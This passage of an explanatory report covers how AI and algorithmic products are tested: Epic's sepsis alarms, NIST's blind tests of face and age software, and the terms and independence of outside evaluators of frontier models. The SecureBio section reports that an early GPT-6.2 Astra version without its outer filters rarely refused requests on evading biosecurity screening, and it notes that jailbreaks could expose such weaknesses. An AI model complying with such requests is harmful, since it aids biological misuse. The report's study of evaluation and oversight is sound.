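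The scoring method may also help explain why the result was worse than chance. It used each patient's highest score, and a longer stay gives the score more chances to spike. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 86 hours, while half of those with sepsis met the criteria within five hours. These explanations don't make the alarm more useful, because doctors on the ward face the same spikes and the same thin early records.

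### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, trained on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which combines suspected infection with failing organs. Epic also let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. Retraining addresses the problem that hurt Workado's text detector, which was that the data in use differed from the data in development. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that by August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organizations still ran the original.

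In 2026, researchers published three outside validations of the new version, including that study. Wong, who led the 2021 test, worked with researchers at four health systems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it without local retraining at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts.

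| Study | Hospital visits or stays | Staff saw alerts | AUC | Cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed in advance) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | No | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version ranks patients much better than the old one and beat it at all four of Wong's sites. Leakage also looks much smaller. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC under Sepsis-3 when they cut off scores at the first antibiotic or culture order, but it fell to 0.75 when they cut off scores at the first lactate order.

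An alarm can seem more accurate than it is when staff see its alerts. Under Sepsis-3, suspected infection means that staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient with failing organs, the patient counts as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the new version, which makes a large distortion less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff.

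The mix of patients can also raise the AUC. About two thirds of the visits at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended without admission. Few of those patients had sepsis, and they were easy to rank below those who did. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

The alarm now ranks patients better but still flags many who do not have sepsis. By a calculation from the published rates, catching 60 percent of cases at Michigan meant flagging about 51 patients a day, about seven of whom had sepsis. The 60 percent also overstates the share of all cases caught. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. They made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm caught about 42 percent of the total.

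The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases, or raise far more alarms, than it expected.

Tuttle and colleagues object to the way most studies calculate the AUC. In their own conventional analysis, they used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, but ward staff don't know when those eight hours begin. When the team instead judged the alarm hour by hour, on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off. When the team simulated eight-hour muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. Retraining on local patients might have improved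 these figures.

A separate model for children, which Nationwide Children's Hospital developed and Epic offers to its customers, did worse. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test on 166,943 emergency visits in New York, in which the model caught 36 percent of 189 sepsis cases and only 3 percent of its alerts were correct. When it raised no alert, the child was free of sepsis 99 percent of the time, but that is weak evidence of accuracy because only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis. Epic replied that the study and the model used different criteria for sepsis, and that children in Atlanta received fluids faster after a hospital system there adopted the model.

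### From a good ranking to fewer deaths

Epic's broader defense is that patients do better where hospitals use its alarms. Its *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) names two health systems, Prisma and North Oaks, where sepsis deaths fell. After the Kamran study, Epic told Becker's that several organizations had published good results, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The defense is fair in principle. The AUC measures only how well a score ranks patients, so a score with a mediocre AUC could still save lives if it led nurses to check the right patients. Even an excellent score could save nobody if doctors were already treating the patients it flagged.

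Dutta and colleagues count only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. It found that patients' odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital were 44 percent lower after a hospital introduced the alert than before. But the study identified sepsis by billing codes, and an alert can lead staff to record milder cases as sepsis. For example, a hospital might record 100 sepsis patients a year, of whom 20 die. If the alert leads staff to record another 50 mild cases that they used to list as simple infections, and two of those patients die, the death rate falls from 20 to about 15 percent even though no patient fared better.

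Other warning systems have similar evidence. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey connected a different Epic score, which predicts general deterioration, directly to its emergency response teams. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that this cut mortality by 18 percent. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports only an association. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a sepsis alarm from Johns Hopkins University, whose developers report nearly 20 percent fewer deaths, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026).

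A randomized trial removes much of the doubt about an alert's effect because chance decides which patients' staff receive it. Staffing, season and recording habits then affect both groups alike, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes such a trial of 598 sepsis patients in an emergency department. An alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. These figures cover only patients with sepsis, so they do not include any harm that false alarms did to others.

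In a Thai trial described in the same review, the model had a very good AUC of 0.93, but the median wait for antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. Staff there were already fast, so there was little room for improvement.

Neither trial tested Epic's revised model, and both Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues call for research on whether it helps patients. If 10 percent of sepsis patients die in the hospital, a trial of the model would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 8 percent. It would need more patients if it assigned whole hospitals instead of individual patients. The four health systems in Wong's study recorded 7,401 sepsis cases, enough for a trial that assigns individual patients.

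## Blind tests run by a government laboratory

The outside tests of Epic's sepsis alarm used different patients and different definitions of sepsis, so their results are hard to compare. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, avoids this problem through sequestered testing. A developer hands over its software or gives the laboratory access to it. The laboratory then runs every product on the same items, which nobody outside the laboratory has seen, and scores them all the same way.

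Developers cannot train on hidden items, so train-test contamination cannot inflate their scores. They also cannot choose data that suits their products, and buyers can compare rival products directly. But the hidden items may differ from the buyer's own cases. Repeated entry can also weaken the test. If a company enters 32 equally good versions, their scores will differ only by luck, and the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level.

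### Submitting face recognition software

NIST has tested face software for years. To enter, a developer signs an agreement, runs its software through a package that NIST supplies, encrypts the software and sends NIST a download link. NIST then runs the package on its own machines to confirm that the software gives the same output there. Entry is free and open to developers anywhere, and each may submit once every four months.

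A face recognition program decides whether two photos show the same person, and it can make two kinds of mistake. A false match lets a stranger unlock a phone, and a false non-match locks out the owner. Patrick Grother, who runs the tests, explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that a fair comparison needs both error rates.

In its one-to-one test, NIST by default sets each program's threshold so that one in a million comparisons of different people gives a false match, then ranks programs by how often they fail to match the same person. A vendor therefore cannot improve its rank by loosening its threshold. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's program failed to match 1.08 percent of border photo pairs showing the same person, ranking 112th among more than 350 programs.

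By the rule of three, showing a rate as low as one in a million takes about 3 million comparisons without a false match. A set of 2,500 faces gives 3.1 million pairs, but pairs that share a face are not independent, and a tester who wants separate rates for men, women and different age groups needs far more faces. In a 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. Most were much more accurate for some groups than for others. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that such gaps remained in September 2026, although the leading products had changed.

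### Estimating age from a face

Age estimation is a different task, because the software guesses a person's age from one photo without needing to identify them. Companies sell the software to websites that must keep children away from adult material, and to shops that sell alcohol. Several US states, including Texas and Utah, have passed laws that require age checks online.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes NIST's test, which uses about 11.5 million photos from four government collections. About 6.2 million come from visa applications in Mexico, 2.7 million from webcams at US borders, 1.5 million from police bookings and 1.1 million from immigration offices. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security support the work and supplied the photos. Neither agency has a product in the ranking, but the photos reflect the agencies' own work and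 include no selfies taken by teenagers signing up for an app.

The main measure is mean absolute error, the average number of years by which an estimate is wrong. In 2014 the best algorithm had an error of 4.3 years on the visa photos. By November 2026 the best, from the US company ROC, had an error of 2.3 years, according to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*.

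This average is a poor guide for an age check. Estimating a 17-year-old's age as 14 or as 20 is a three-year error either way, but only the second lets the teenager in. In the August 2025 edition of the NIST report, one algorithm from ROC and one from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology both had an average error of 3.2 years on immigration photos of people aged 18 to 24. But ROC's algorithm judged 1.3 percent of boys aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older, compared with 15.7 percent for Neurotechnology's.

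Because age estimates are often wrong by a few years, shops usually set a challenge age above the legal limit. Under the British "Challenge 25" policy, customers who look younger than 25 must prove that they are 18. NIST therefore also reports a false-positive rate, which is the share of underage people whose estimate reaches the challenge age, and a false-negative rate, which is the share of adults whose estimate falls below it, so they must show other proof.

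### A slip in a combined rate

The false-positive rate rises steeply with age, so it depends on which minors are in the test. At a challenge age of 25, the July 2025 version from the British company Yoti accepted 1 percent of 14-year-olds and 6.7 percent of 17-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues combine the rates for each age into a single figure:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i\,F_i}{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of the population aged $i$, $p_i$ is the chance that someone of that age tries to get past the check, and $F_i$ is the false-positive rate at that age. For illustration, they assume that 60 percent of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1 percent of 13-year-olds would, so the result should depend mostly on 17-year-olds.

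However, the printed formula for $p_i$ falls with age instead of rising. The published combined rates match the published rates for each age if 14-year-olds get about 64 percent of the weight and 17-year-olds about 3 percent. The combined rate for Yoti's version is published as 1.6 percent, but the weights described in the text would make it about 5.4 percent. Outsiders can find and correct this error because NIST publishes the rate for every age. No hospital could check the error rate that Pieces advertised in this way.

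The table uses the corrected weights for that version and for one that the French company Idemia submitted in June 2025.

| Product and challenge age | Underage people accepted | Adults asked for other proof |
|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 25 | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| Idemia, 28 | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Yoti, 25 | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| Yoti, 28 | 1.5% | 15.2% |

At a challenge age of 25, Yoti's product challenges fewer adults than the other product but accepts more than three times as many minors. With Yoti's challenge age raised to 28, the two products accept the same number of minors, and the shares of adults they challenge differ by about one percentage point. A buyer who compared them only at 25 would overestimate the difference between them.

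Even a corrected average does not show differences between groups. Yoti's version classified 12 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia as 25 or older, compared with 2 percent of boys the same age from the same region and 0.6 percent of boys from Eastern Europe.

### Results in November 2026

NIST updated its results on November 6, 2026. At a legal age of 18 and a challenge age of 25, the best algorithm on border photos, from Intellicheck, accepted 0.2 percent of underage men and 0.3 percent of underage women. Biometric Update then checked which of 61 algorithms accepted fewer than 1 percent of underage people of each sex, at British and American drinking ages, on every type of photo. Only a newer version of Idemia's algorithm did, with a worst rate of 0.8 percent.

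Such low rates depend on the gap between the legal age and the challenge age, which is hard to keep when a website wants to admit 16-year-olds and exclude younger children. The best algorithm for ages 13 to 17 has an average error of 1.45 years. If its errors followed a bell curve centered on the true age and the website set no higher challenge age, about 29 percent of children one year below the limit would pass. The real share could be higher, because Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* found that algorithms broadly tend to overestimate young people's ages. A higher challenge age would stop more children but also many 16-year-olds, who may have no other proof of age.

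The top-ranked algorithm also changes with the weight an analyst gives each age, as Singal (2026) notes in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*. ROC leads across all ages, while Innovatrics leads among teenagers. A buyer who picks the top-ranked product without checking the age group could easily choose the wrong one.

### Photos, live use and versions

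Vendors can fairly object that NIST's photos differ from their customers'. Yoti trains its software mainly on close-cropped selfies, and its chief executive, Robin Tombs, argues that independent tests should use phone selfies. On its own selfies, Yoti reports accepting 0.04 percent of people aged 14 to 17 at a challenge age of 25. On NIST's immigration photos, the July 2025 version accepted 0.8 percent of boys and 5.6 percent of girls the same age. Newer software, better photos and a different mix of ages could all contribute to the gap. Until someone independent tests the software on a hidden collection of selfies, it will be unclear how much of the gap is due to the photos, and the 0.04 percent figure will rest on Yoti's own testing.

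Hanaoka and colleagues also state that the test leaves out disguises, makeup, and live sessions in which a person can try again. Retrying may matter, because when they ran the algorithms on a 60-second video of Grother, the estimates varied considerably even while he sat nearly still. As with jailbreak prompts, the success rate for a single attempt understates the chance of passing over repeated attempts. Ten independent attempts at 2 percent each would give a 17-year-old an 18 percent chance of passing, though real attempts are not fully independent.

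The version a vendor submits to NIST may also differ from the one it sells. NIST describes the entries as prototypes that may not be available as finished products, and it neither certifies them nor sets a minimum accuracy. Accuracy can change a lot between versions. According to Biometric Update, a new version from Shufti cut its false-positive rates for men by more than half on border photos, but raised the rate for women to 13.8 percent at the British threshold. Its average error on children rose from 2.9 to 11.9 years. NIST gives each submission its own name and number, so a buyer can at least ask whether the tested version is the one on sale.

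Entry is voluntary, as it was in the Vals AI test that the largest legal research companies avoided, but buyers of face software put more pressure on vendors to take part. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* says that many public and private contracts expect a NIST result, and some explicitly require one. NIST's tables also list companies that did badly by name alongside the others, including a Chinese company whose software judged more than a third of 14- to 17-year-olds to be 25 or older.

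### The AI Technology Evaluation

On July 27, 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which extends sequestered testing to general AI models. Organizations can supply a private dataset and a task to learn how leading models perform on it, or submit a model to learn how it compares with others. Anyone who accepts the agreement and rules can apply, but NIST will accept very few tests and models in the first of four phases (NIST, 2026). It plans to publish each model's name, task, score and measure of uncertainty.

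The first three tasks all involve images. They come from NIST's *AITE Overview*, and the scores come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*.

| Task | Question for the model | Items | Score of the example model, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny structures that trap electrons) | Does this chart show one dot, two or none? | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Genomics | Are all the listed genetic variants correct? | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
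| Public safety | Do three video frames show an emergency? | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

Lower scores are better. The genomics score averages the two error rates, so a model that guessed at random or answered "yes" to everything would score 0.5. The example model did worse than that, which is unlikely to be luck with 10,000 items. The public safety score is less certain, since the top of its interval is more than three times the bottom.

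In mid-August 2026, this example was the only model with results. NIST identified it only as an open-source model released in fall 2025, so the program had not yet compared any products. The three tasks measure skill at reading images, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* described the program as focused on model safety. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks.

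### Text and watermark challenges

Another NIST program, GenAI, tests detectors of AI-made content, including the kind of product Workado sold. Some teams build text generators, others write prompts for them, and others try to tell the resulting text from human writing. The detectors are therefore tested on text made to fool them. NIST's *GenAI* plan for 2026 also has detectors predict what share of the public would believe a text's main message.

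NIST scores detectors by AUC and by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a detector's score and the correct answer, which is 1 for AI text and 0 for human text. A score of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 if the text is AI-written and 0.81 if a human wrote it. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25. The Brier score penalizes confident false accusations, which AUC can miss, but a university would still need to know the false-positive rate at the threshold it plans to use.

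NIST (2025) reports that 11 teams made 348 valid detector submissions to a pilot that began in 2024. The workshop slides identify teams only by code and sector (university, industry or government). This may encourage teams to enter, but buyers cannot tell which product did well. For the 2026 text challenge, NIST scheduled a trial run in September and October but set no dates for the two main phases. It also scheduled an October launch for a challenge on image watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark a picture as AI-made. NIST plans to test both how well developers embed the signals and how well detectors find them.

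### Guardrails and hallucination checkers

Neither AITE's three tasks nor the GenAI challenges test guardrails or hallucination checkers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested Anthropic's filters by attacking them, but it had the company's help and did not rank them against competitors' filters.

AITE could in principle fill this gap. A hospital could supply AI-written notes in which doctors have marked the errors, or a bank could supply attacks on its chatbot, and NIST could privately test competing products on this data. A filter reads text and returns a verdict, which is simpler than interpreting a genome. NIST would still have to decide which borderline prompts count as harmful, a question on which Lakera's likely definition differs from the one in BELLS-O. A hidden test is also a fixed list, so a filter would still need red-teaming.

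### The draft TEVV-Athlon framework

A buyer can also run its own evaluation. On August 7, 2026, NIST published a draft guide to doing so, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and invited comments until October 6. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In the four-stage method, an organization starts with its goals and uses them to build a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks" related to what it wants to measure.

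For example, a hospital buying note-writing software might set a goal of preventing wrong treatment. It could choose unsupported statements and omissions as two blocks. In one event, doctors might compare 300 randomly chosen notes with the original consultations, while a tool records how long each correction takes. The notes would come from the hospital's own cases, unlike NIST's hidden photos.

The framework supplies no hidden data or common scoring, so two hospitals that followed it might not be able to compare their results. The quality of the evidence also depends on the organization. A writer at Corporate Compliance Insights warns from experience that companies can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without having assessed the right risk. The draft is meant to prevent this by having companies state their objectives before they choose what to measure.

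## Outside evaluators of frontier models and the terms they work under

NIST picks the photos and sets the terms for its face recognition tests, and a company that wants a score accepts them. Outside evaluators of frontier models, the most capable AI models, usually have to accept the company's terms. In 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators that SecureBio helped write, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

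The less time evaluators have, the less a clean result can prove. If an evaluator reads 100 of a model's replies a day and finds nothing dangerous, then after four days the true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as 0.75 percent, by the rule of three. After 20 days, that upper limit falls to 0.15 percent. Software can score far more replies, but somebody has to check that it scores them correctly.

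A short schedule also leaves less time to catch mistakes, such as testing models on different settings. On October 30, OpenAI corrected a score that SecureBio had measured for GPT-6 Astra on a test of rare expert knowledge, lowering it from 61.6 to 59.2 percent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI made the correction because GPT-6 Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the models it was compared with had not. The change is small, and nobody has shown that haste caused the error.

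SecureBio had more time with the next version, 15 weekdays, but still fewer than 20. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists first access on October 26, an updated version on November 6, and a final report on November 13, four days before the public release. OpenAI supplied several versions of the model, including one with its outer biological filters switched off. An early version without those filters rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI sent an updated version that refused every request.

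The versions with all their safeguards on had refused every time. An evaluator with only the public product would have seen only refusals and missed the weakness behind the outer filters, which a successful jailbreak might have exposed. Buyers of any layered safety product therefore have good reason to want each layer tested separately.

SecureBio's first schedule was not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power."

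### What AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. On December 4, 2025, the forum published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist.

SecureBio has published an account of how it applies the standard. It tells readers which versions of a model it had, for how long, and whether that was enough. It discloses funding, or the lack of it, in every public report and never accepts money that depends on the result. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavorable. When SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

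Two clauses of AEF-1 deal directly with independence. Section 2.2 requires that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." The checklist questions for Section 2.4 include whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors."

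AEF-1 firmly bans control, but it relies on disclosure for time and most conflicts. An evaluator can therefore follow it while working under bad conditions, provided that it reports them, as SecureBio did with its four days. Texas had also relied on disclosure when it let Pieces choose between disclosing its method and hiring an auditor, but AEF-1 extends disclosure to the auditor.

### Ties that the checklist misses

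Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compares these clauses with conflict-of-interest rules in science and medicine and finds many gaps. One comes from the word "simultaneously," which limits the AEF-1 question to current jobs. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer "no." The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

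Bak-Coleman reports that one member of a team that assessed Anthropic in the fall of 2026 was in talks with the company about a job, yet the team's checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also describes a researcher who left OpenAI, joined an evaluator and worked on a report that covered OpenAI. That report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

Section 2.2 also concerns control by the company under test and does not mention its rivals. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still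 holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

These gaps are real, but the general clause in section 2.4 is broader than the questions under it. An honest evaluator would mention a job offer even if no question covered it, and Bak-Coleman found the job talks by reading the evaluator's own disclosures. The checklist is weakest when an evaluator discloses only what the questions cover. Adding one sentence with a time limit like the one at PNAS would close much of the gap.

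Evaluators' hope of future access is harder to regulate than their financial interests. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry about not being invited back, and a financial disclosure form would not record that worry.

### METR's disclosures

The team in the Anthropic case came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies for years. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But the companies give it access to unreleased models and free use of their products, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as for the evaluations. METR disclosed that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies," as quoted by NPR with slight changes. It also works from a research center that hosts some AI company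 staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a pattern in which many of the forum's twelve members depend on donors from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, and staff move between evaluators, foundations and AI companies. The chief executive of one evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, defended these ties to NPR by saying that people who understand these systems have mostly met through work.

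Ties like these make bias possible but don't prove it, so an evaluator's record matters too. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report on AI that automates AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would not have published that criticism. One critical review cannot show how often METR held back, but it is better evidence of independence than a policy document.

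### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. People in the field call this embedding. Accenture already had a commercial partnership with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies. According to NPR, the press releases about the evaluation did not mention this potential conflict of interest, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

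On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people. *Minimum Conditions* argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company, a condition Accenture would probably fail. They should also have the access that the company gives its own highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues even if their report is unflattering. Many of the signatories run evaluation organizations that could compete with Accenture for this work, which is a reason to check their argument but not to dismiss it. Accenture earns more if Anthropic's products sell well, and a serious safety finding could hurt sales.

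OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the agreements include access to unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible for the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

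Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, a team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

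So readers of Apollo's reports will at least know where something is missing. But the rule on employees gives OpenAI a partial veto over what may be the most useful source, since staff often know which records are worth asking for. Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that.

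### Why companies limit access

Security is the first concern for a company that keeps its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private, because any outsider with deep access could leak or steal them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) accepts this concern but adds that evaluators need privacy too, since a company that can read their questions can train its next model on them.

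To protect its evaluations, SecureBio keeps some tasks private and compares a model's scores on them with the model's scores on the shared tasks. If a model did much better on the shared tasks, SecureBio would suspect that the model had seen them in training. SecureBio also gives companies summary scores instead of results for each task, so that they cannot work on the particular tasks their model failed.

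Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in the fall of 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed a lot from the published report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

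Both of his reasons may be sincere, and the second concerns safety. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the removed material included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about the evidence they would most like to see.

The third reason is speed. Companies are releasing new models faster than ever, and each week of testing before a release delays a product in a competitive market. Speed explains the short schedules better than security does, because giving an evaluator 20 days instead of four doesn't make a model easier to steal if the evaluator uses the same controlled connection.

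Secure enclaves may reduce the conflict over secrecy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes work in which Carly Tryens argues for these protected computing environments, where an evaluator can run agreed tests without either side handing over everything it knows. Enclaves would not ease the time constraints on evaluations.

### Who pays the tester

Evaluators who accept free access, payment of their costs or consulting contracts from the company they are testing depend on it to some degree. Donations avoid this, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls them unpredictable and too small to support a growing field. It proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator relies on the company it is testing. The fund would start with money from members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's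 own safety body. Evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, so they would have a reason to avoid conclusions that embarrassed all the contributors at once.

The choice of evaluator matters as much as payment. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20 percent chance of missing a serious problem. A company that hires one at random gets a wrongly clean report 20 percent of the time. If it can quietly consult all five and publish only the most favorable report, the chance that at least one is wrongly clean is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67 percent, even if all five evaluators are honest. The Vals AI legal ranking had the same distortion because vendors could withdraw before publication.

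A rule requiring companies to register each evaluation before it starts and publish every result would prevent this, but no such rule covers frontier models. NPR's sources describe no common standard for what goes into a published report, and Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, calls transparency "quite poor overall."

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a system closer to financial auditing. Auditors would get deep, secure access to confidential information, check the company's claims, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm while still in internal use.

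The proposal grades audits by how much a reader can conclude from them.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | What remains unverified | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Whether that information is complete, and most risks elsewhere in the company | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
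| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Whether the company is deliberately deceiving the auditor | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems and processes more fully, with fewer assumptions | Deception can still not be ruled out | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters to the result | Harm that nobody could have foreseen | Not yet feasible |

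The last entry under "unverified" is an inference, since no audit can cover a danger nobody thought to look for. By these definitions, a four-day test of one model could reach AAL-1 at most. METR's 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data came closer to AAL-2, but addressed only one question about the speed of research.

The levels are useful because they show how much an auditor verified, which the word "audited" leaves out. A company could truthfully advertise an outside audit at AAL-1 even if the auditor took the company's word on everything important. Pieces' hospital customers faced a version of this problem, and so would a buyer of a citation checker whose auditor saw only test results the seller selected.

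Brundage and colleagues also propose that each audit report state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and expire when those conditions change. A finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. Under their proposal, auditors would disclose financial relationships and wait before moving to or from industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body modeled on the one that oversees American financial auditors could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

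The paper's contributors include staff at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and an AI insurance company, all of which would gain from a larger market for audits. The contributors don't all endorse every claim. The two upper levels of audit are still research goals, so nobody can yet buy an audit that would detect a company determined to cheat.

### Guidance from governments, the industry and Carnegie Mellon

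The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which joins nine countries and the European Union, published its first best-practice document in July 2026. The document addresses how to run a test. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2026) covers automated evaluations, which use repeatable methods and score each item without direct human judgment, often with a language model as the grader. UK AISI expects shared methods to make results from different evaluators easier to compare.

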